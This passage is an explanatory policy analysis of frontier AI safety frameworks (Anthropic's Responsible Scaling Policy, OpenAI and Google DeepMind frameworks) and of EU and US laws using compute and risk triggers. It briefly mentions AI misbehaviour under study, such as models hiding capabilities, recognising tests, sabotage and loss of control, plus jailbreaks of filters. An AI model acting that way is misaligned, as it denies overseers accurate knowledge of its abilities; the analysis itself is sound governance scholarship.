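The required safeguards should match the threat. To guard against amateur weapon-makers, Anthropic promises to use classifiers, check the trusted users it exempts from them, and reward outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions). It also protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without restrictions.

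Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both, and report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The policy also has to settle what happens if the model is ready before the safeguards. If it lets the company go ahead anyway, the commitment is closer to a forecast of which safeguards will be ready.

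Many policies group thresholds and safeguards into risk tiers, with stricter requirements at each higher tier. Tiers are easy to explain and check. But because the requirements jump at each boundary, a company has a reason to conclude that its model is just below one. A sliding scale, whose strictness rises continuously with a measured quantity, would remove the jump, but it would need a much better measure of danger than any company has for biological weapons.

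### How early the work has to start

The right margin depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months. In six months the measure grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so work on the safeguards must start by the time the model reaches 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the threshold. If a company waited until 50%, its model would reach the threshold in four months, two months before the safeguards were ready.

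In general, if the measure doubles every d months and the safeguards take T months, the company must start work on them when the measure reaches 2^(−T/d) of the threshold. This assumes that the company always knows how capable its models are. If it tests them every three months, a model could pass 35% of the threshold the day after a test, and the company would not find out for almost three months. It should therefore add three months to T and start work if any result is above 21% of the threshold.

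| Capability doubles every | Safeguards take | Time between tests | Start work at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | Continuous testing | 35% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21% |
| 4 months | 12 months | Continuous testing | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 6 months | Continuous testing | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4% |

If the tests detect only half of what a model can do, every figure in the last column halves again.

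Anthropic's 2023 policy included a numerical margin: its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic now illustrates a normal rate of progress with ninefold growth in effective compute per year, and double that rate with 81-fold growth. A sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months at the normal rate but less than five at the doubled rate. A fixed margin therefore gives less warning when AI is speeding up AI research, which is when a company most needs it.

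Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic then removed the number from the policy because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That was a fair description of the science, but a company still has to decide when to start work, and outsiders can't check whether it started early enough without a stated margin.

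### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

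A second version followed in October 2024. Anthropic would now make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than run tests fixed in advance. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards under the first version, but signs of autonomy like this would now only prompt further tests. Most of the changes gave the company more discretion, but it also added a new constraint, a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

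Anthropic's review of the first year also found that the company had completed one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests had left out standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating a model's abilities was low.

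In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Relaxing a standard shortly before having to meet it looks bad, but Anthropic had a reasonable argument that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak, which many people could use, than from one of the few employees able to steal a model.

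### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without knowing whether its model had passed the threshold. It has since described a "zone of ambiguity" in biological testing. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, since someone who can get good answers to written questions from a model may still fail in the laboratory.

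Better evidence takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If capability doubles every four months, a nine-month study ends with results for a model about a fifth as capable as the newest one.

Anthropic wasn't sure whether its model was dangerous, but it adopted the safeguards anyway, at a reasonable cost. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and a company can't make that case very well when it has doubts about its own model. Such doubt is also likely to discourage companies from adopting more expensive safeguards. A company may readily add a filter on weak evidence, but it would be much more reluctant to withhold its best model for a year.

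The thresholds for AI research caused similar trouble. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which its policy required a detailed argument about misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. But the company said that ruling out that level was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

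### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version drops the general commitment to hold back a model, whatever other companies do, until its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It also has no fixed lists of controls for future safety levels.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to make a convincing argument that neither a leading state nor any insider, even the company's own chief executive, could steal or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research much stronger security, keep central records of all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour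 and improve its search for jailbreaks. These measures are useful, but a company could carry out all of them and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when people would most want a company to be cautious. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

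The company gave several reasons for the change:

- If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to study the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.
- The zone of ambiguity weakened the public case for expensive measures.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness over regulation.
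- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, an American research institute, which described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The last reason is the most convincing, because promising to meet a requirement that can't be met amounts to promising to stop. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The argument about careless rivals is more speculative, because it assumes that a pause would not persuade any competitor or government to follow. Anthropic had originally hoped that its example would persuade them.

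In place of the old commitment, Anthropic added three ways for others to judge its work. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as binding. One goal was to propose a "regulatory ladder" of laws that tighten with risk. Another was to become better at finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the jailbreak goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

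Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are, what protects against the danger, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic defended eight claims about misalignment, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults was low. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

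The third addition is external review, which becomes compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic tried external review before it was compulsory for any model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light exercise based only on the company's internal report. The reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

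### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of version 3.0 accused Anthropic of breaking its word. The original policy was valuable because it committed the company to stop when stopping was costly, and Anthropic withdrew that commitment before it ever had to stop. It had encouraged people to rely on the commitment. As late as October 2024, it described its policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, says that many employees had joined because Anthropic was known for responsible practices. If those practices included the promise to pause, some employees joined partly because of a commitment that Anthropic later withdrew.

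The main reply is that Anthropic never made an irrevocable promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably.

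Karnofsky is right about the wording, and changing the policy openly was better than keeping a promise on paper while planning to ignore it. But this defence also supports much of the critics' point. If a company can withdraw a commitment whenever it expects keeping it to be a mistake, outsiders are relying on the company's judgment at that moment, and the commitment adds less than it seemed to. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it believed safe AI was impossible, but that too leaves the decision to the company.

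### The first threshold under the new policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it made clear that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause far more damage than Covid-19. The new one covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a team would need, for weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse. It therefore requires less potential damage but arguably more help from the model. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

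The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to define, and Anthropic changed its wording in April and again in July. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In this second case, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

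Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates with a simple model that researchers would initially have to work about four to nine times as fast.

By autumn 2026, people with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold, though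 most leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it is a poor basis for a decision. The public couldn't settle the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, which the company said it did to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust the reviewers about the very threshold at which external review becomes compulsory.

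On November 10, in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, so it is unclear which model, if any, counts as highly capable under the policy.

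The 2023 policy would have required a company that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards to pause. Version 3.4 called for the security research, record-keeping and other plans described above. On November 30, Anthropic nevertheless postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

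The delay is some evidence for Anthropic's view that it can act cautiously without a binding commitment. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it. But Amodei described the delay as a proactive decision, not a response to an incident, and the company chose its length. He also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

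### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical level if it could open up entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. The framework uses "critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds as a safety margin.

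| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
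| If safeguards are not ready | No general duty to pause | No release at High; development stops at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No general release until the company approves a safety argument |

OpenAI's commitment to stop development at the Critical level is now closer to Anthropic's original policy than Anthropic's current policy is. But the commitment applies to models far more capable than those at the High level, and OpenAI can revise it, as Anthropic revised its own. OpenAI also encountered the zone of ambiguity in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

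OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer, saying in February 2025 that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

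The argument for such clauses is that a company's safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fairly persuasive for misuse. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so a second one of similar ability adds little to the danger. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each company's system can go wrong by itself. If two unprotected systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1.99%, almost double the risk from one. Neither company's clause distinguishes misuse from loss of control, although OpenAI's test of overall risk should lead the company to do so.

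Even for misuse, each company can cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer, but this sets no fixed minimum, since the other developer's safeguards could be very weak. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer, deciding which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

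## The case for triggers written into law

If OpenAI and a rival can each relax their safeguards because the other's are weak, neither company's policy sets a minimum for the industry, but a law could. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Skladany calls the companies' if-then commitments promising but insufficient, because they do not apply to every developer, carry no penalties, and let private companies decide what is safe enough. Skladany wants legislatures to write the triggers instead.

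Applying one rule to every developer answers part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause. A company that holds back a dangerous model loses much less if the law makes its competitors do the same. There would be fewer careless rivals, but some would remain, because a legislature can bind only developers that do business in its territory and AI laws usually exempt developers below a certain size.

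A legal duty is also harder to drop. Anthropic rewrote its policy on its own, whereas a legislature has to vote in public to repeal a law. Legislatures do weaken safety rules, as Congress did for aircraft certification in 2018, but opponents can object before the vote.

Companies can still influence rules that are set in public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS, reports that two state bills dropped compulsory outside evaluation of models before becoming law, amid opposition from industry. New York's bill had included it at first, and California's had added it in July 2025. California's earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all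 omit the shutdown requirement. In general, the strictest bills failed, and the ones that passed mostly required what leading companies were already doing.

### Laws written for several futures

Legislators often put off regulating a new technology because they don't know how it will develop. Skladany proposes passing laws now that take effect only if specific events occur, and describes three tools for doing this.

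A decision tree sets out different rules for different outcomes. For example, it could bring in extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich if AI destroys jobs, or improve sick leave and cut subsidies to companies if AI creates jobs. Skladany recommends decision trees for AI's effects on society because nobody knows whether those effects will be good or bad.

He prefers triggers and sliding scales for the models themselves because he assumes they will keep getting more powerful. To limit manipulation, for example, a sliding scale could ban more and more material about human psychological weaknesses from training data as models improve, while a trigger could ban all of it once a model reached a set score on a benchmark. He would also tighten background checks on AI engineers as models became more powerful, much as governments do for staff with higher security clearances.

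Laws like these should be easier to pass, because few of their provisions would apply immediately. Skladany also thinks they would give companies more certainty, since developers would know in advance which requirements a new capability would trigger. He adds that legislators could amend the rules whenever circumstances changed. That flexibility is sensible, but companies would lose some of the certainty if the rules could change.

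The proposal's main weakness is measurement. Skladany cites legal scholarship on laws that adjust themselves, but no existing trigger law as a precedent, although there are some. The United States, for example, automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. This works because officials already publish unemployment rates regularly, and no employer can do much to change them. There is no equivalent statistic for how dangerous an AI model is, and a developer that knows which benchmark score will trigger a rule has a reason to stay just below it. Choosing the benchmarks is most of the difficulty, and Skladany leaves that to legislators and their advisers.

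### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

Another kind of trigger depends on the cost of obeying the law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a law paper by one author who leans towards regulating AI and one who leans against it, predicts that AI will soon do much of the work that regulation requires. This could include testing other models for dangerous abilities, writing reports and watching for incidents. An "automatability trigger" would keep a rule dormant until AI could do most of this work cheaply.

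The paper gives sample wording for a law that would fine people for exporting certain models' weights without authorisation. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of computing power in training and that make a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost, compared with using the internet. Testing for this currently takes a lot of expert labour, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

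- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every company on fair terms
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

Even with these error rates, most of the models flagged could be harmless if dangerous models are rare. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. The test would probably catch all five, but it would also flag about ten harmless ones, or two-thirds of all those flagged. The human check could identify the harmless models, at some expense.

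A bigger difficulty is showing that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident of this, an evaluator would need to run it on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss. By the time there were 300 models that could help a novice engineer a pathogen, the law would be far too late. Evaluators could build dangerous models for testing, but these might not resemble the ones that companies produce by accident. The sample wording does let the Secretary use reasonable discretion, so weaker evidence might be enough.

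The paper acknowledges that such a law could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools for compliance, and says the law's appeal depends on whether policymakers are more afraid of acting too soon or too late. Where the harm has no clear ceiling, acting too late is usually the worse mistake. Legislators could reduce this risk by having the rule take effect when the automated test is ready or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

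Automatability triggers also work best for duties whose cost AI can reduce, such as reports and routine tests. AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company releases a model's weights, and it cannot guard a data centre. A legislature that waited for those duties to become cheap might never impose them.

### What the four laws require

None of the four main laws on frontier models uses an automatability trigger. They rely on the size of the model, usually combined with the size of the company.

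The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, although its developer can try to rebut this. Developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP have only basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same test. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes the transparency provisions in Illinois's SB 315 as substantially identical to those in the other two states. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state as the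 first to require them of large frontier developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Size test | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the EU's AI Office | 10^26 FLOP and, for the main duties, revenue above $500m | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
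| Harm covered | Serious incidents, including a single death | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Similar to California, but without whistleblower protection | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits |
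| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Who can change the size test | AI Office can add smaller models | Legislature | Legislature, though a state agency has some power to make rules | Legislature |

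The tenfold difference in compute greatly changes how many models each law covers. CSIS counted the models above each threshold in May 2026, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. Three were above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

Those figures also show how hard it is for outsiders to check a compute trigger, because usually only the developer knows how much compute it has used. The list of three included nothing from Anthropic, whose Mythos model had alarmed the White House in April with its hacking abilities. Mythos was probably missing because Epoch had no estimate for it, not because Anthropic had used little compute to train it.

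### Where a catastrophe begins

The American laws do not cover every way AI could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. California's definition, for example, counts only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 100 separate cyberattacks that each caused $20 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. The definition also leaves out the gradual, widely spread harms that worry Kolt.

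The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. So a developer has to report many more incidents in Europe, but often has more time to do so. Under the EU's code of practice, it has ten days to report a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and two for a serious disruption to infrastructure. This order makes sense if the purpose is to limit harm that is still spreading.

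A low floor is more useful for learning than a high one, because small incidents are more common and can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. The American laws partly make up for their high floor by requiring reports of some dangerous events that harmed no one, such as a loss of control over a model. But the safety frameworks they require cover only catastrophic risk, so a company can leave out any danger it expects to kill fewer than 50 people.

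### Whether a capped fine can work

These laws define a catastrophe by a minimum amount of harm, with no upper limit, but they cap the fines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the minimum property damage that counts as catastrophic.

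This comparison makes the laws look weaker than they are, because the fines punish companies for breaching specific duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. Victims of a catastrophe can still sue for the harm. A fine therefore needs to be large relative to the cost of complying with the duty rather than the cost of the disaster.

Suppose a company considers only the money and expects a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $500,000, so it deters the company only from breaking duties that cost less than that to meet. Reporting an incident or writing a basic framework might well cost less, but delaying the release of a leading model by a month would cost a large developer far more.

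California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework says the developer will hold back a dangerous model, releasing the model anyway would break the law, but a $1 million fine would be a weak deterrent. The developer might still obey to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws later. The duty also gives it a reason to promise less, since the state can penalise it only for breaking promises it has made. Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms.

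European fines increase with the size of the company. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If it had a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected cost would be €300 million, which is enough to deter it from skipping some expensive safeguards.

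So capped fines do not defeat the purpose of laws that mainly require disclosure. They would be a serious weakness in a law that required costly safeguards or long delays, especially if the cap did not depend on the size of the company or the length of the violation. And even an unlimited fine would do little to deter a company that could not pay it.

### Duties that rise with risk and duties that switch on once

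Supporters of adaptive laws want obligations to grow as models become more dangerous, but most of the duties in the four laws take effect once and don't increase after that. A developer in California that meets both parts of the size test has to publish a framework and assess its models for catastrophic risk. If its next model is ten times as capable, its duties stay the same.

California's law requires a company's framework to describe the company's own risk thresholds and how it will reduce the risks. The safeguards may therefore become stricter as models improve, but only if the company has said they will. The law turns a company's if-then commitments into legal duties without specifying what the commitments should be.

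The European code comes closer to making obligations rise with risk, because it requires developers to reduce each risk to an acceptable level. A more dangerous model should therefore need stronger safeguards, even if it falls into the same legal category as a harmless one. But each developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether that standard is reasonable.

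Deadlines for reporting incidents also depend on the danger. All three states require a report within 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. This is the state laws' clearest example of a duty that becomes stricter as the danger grows, though it applies only after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic's planned "regulatory ladder" would go further by making legal duties in general rise with risk. The company's earlier proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, concentrated on disclosure by the largest developers, and CSIS counts it among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. The legally required wait that Amodei has since proposed would fit the ladder approach, because the duty would depend on what the model could do and not only on the company's size.

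### The two federal bills

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which covered topics from AI audits to school education. It would also have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock, who studies AI law, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed passing it as written, mainly because courts might read "specifically regulating" as covering many other state laws.

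In July they introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would override state laws on a narrower set of subjects: transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the override is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

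The bill has three tiers, and developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with over 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, register with the government |
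| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn | Have a licensed independent body assess its safeguards continuously |

The obligations in each tier depend on how much a developer has spent on AI, not on how dangerous its models are. Suppose a developer that has spent $900 million on AI trains a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons. It stays in the lowest tier and doesn't need a safety framework, while a company that has spent $10 billion on much safer models may need continuous assessment. The sponsors chose this test partly to protect small companies. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says that it lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". A company's spending is a reasonable measure of whether it can afford an audit, but it is less useful for deciding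 whether the audit is needed.

One part of the bill does depend directly on risk. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can temporarily suspend or restrict it, whichever tier its developer is in.

The fines are also larger than in California or New York because they accumulate. The maximum for most violations is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went without a framework for six months could owe about $180 million. The maximum for breaking an emergency order is $10 million per day.

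The standard for the independent assessments is more troublesome. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a cost-benefit test, so it has the problem of pricing the worst case. Suppose a model offers $1 trillion of benefits and its only risk is human extinction. At Posner's minimum of $600 trillion for extinction, the model passes if the risk is below 1 in 600. At $80 quadrillion, which values each life at $10 million, the risk has to be below 1 in 80,000. The definition does not specify which figure to use, so two competent assessors could agree on the probability of disaster and still reach opposite conclusions.

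The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn of 2026. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus in Congress and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

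### Who should be able to move the threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, because more companies can afford to train models above it, including harmless ones. When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2023, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million. SB 1047 tried to solve this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

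As algorithms improve, however, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match an old 10^26 FLOP model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Raising the threshold would exempt more models, both harmless and dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

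An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tried to deal with this by naming a technique. It covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS links the provision to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model. But developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, and the final law dropped the provision.

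The alternative is to let someone update the threshold, which legislators have tried to do in several ways. The EU gives its AI Office the most freedom, letting it designate a particular model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would have required a new law. A federal bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, another bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would need a joint resolution of Congress.

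Requiring legislators' approval is more democratic but much slower. Congress has struggled to pass any AI safety law, so it may not approve a new threshold quickly, especially if the affected companies object. The EU's approach is faster, but officials could use it to burden a company they disliked or to extend the rules well beyond what legislators intended.

Refusing to delegate also causes problems. Illinois's law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have "demonstrated competence", but it gives no agency explicit power to define these phrases. Since AI companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the independent bodies that assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a body's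 licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the body had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

An agency's leaders also have to be willing to use its powers. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If a sceptical official is responsible for updating a threshold, it may stay out of date even if the law allows a change. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies read broad powers into vague laws, so legislators would have to state clearly what the agency can do.

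*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary must review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years and can raise but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But if better algorithms made models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary would have no power to include them.

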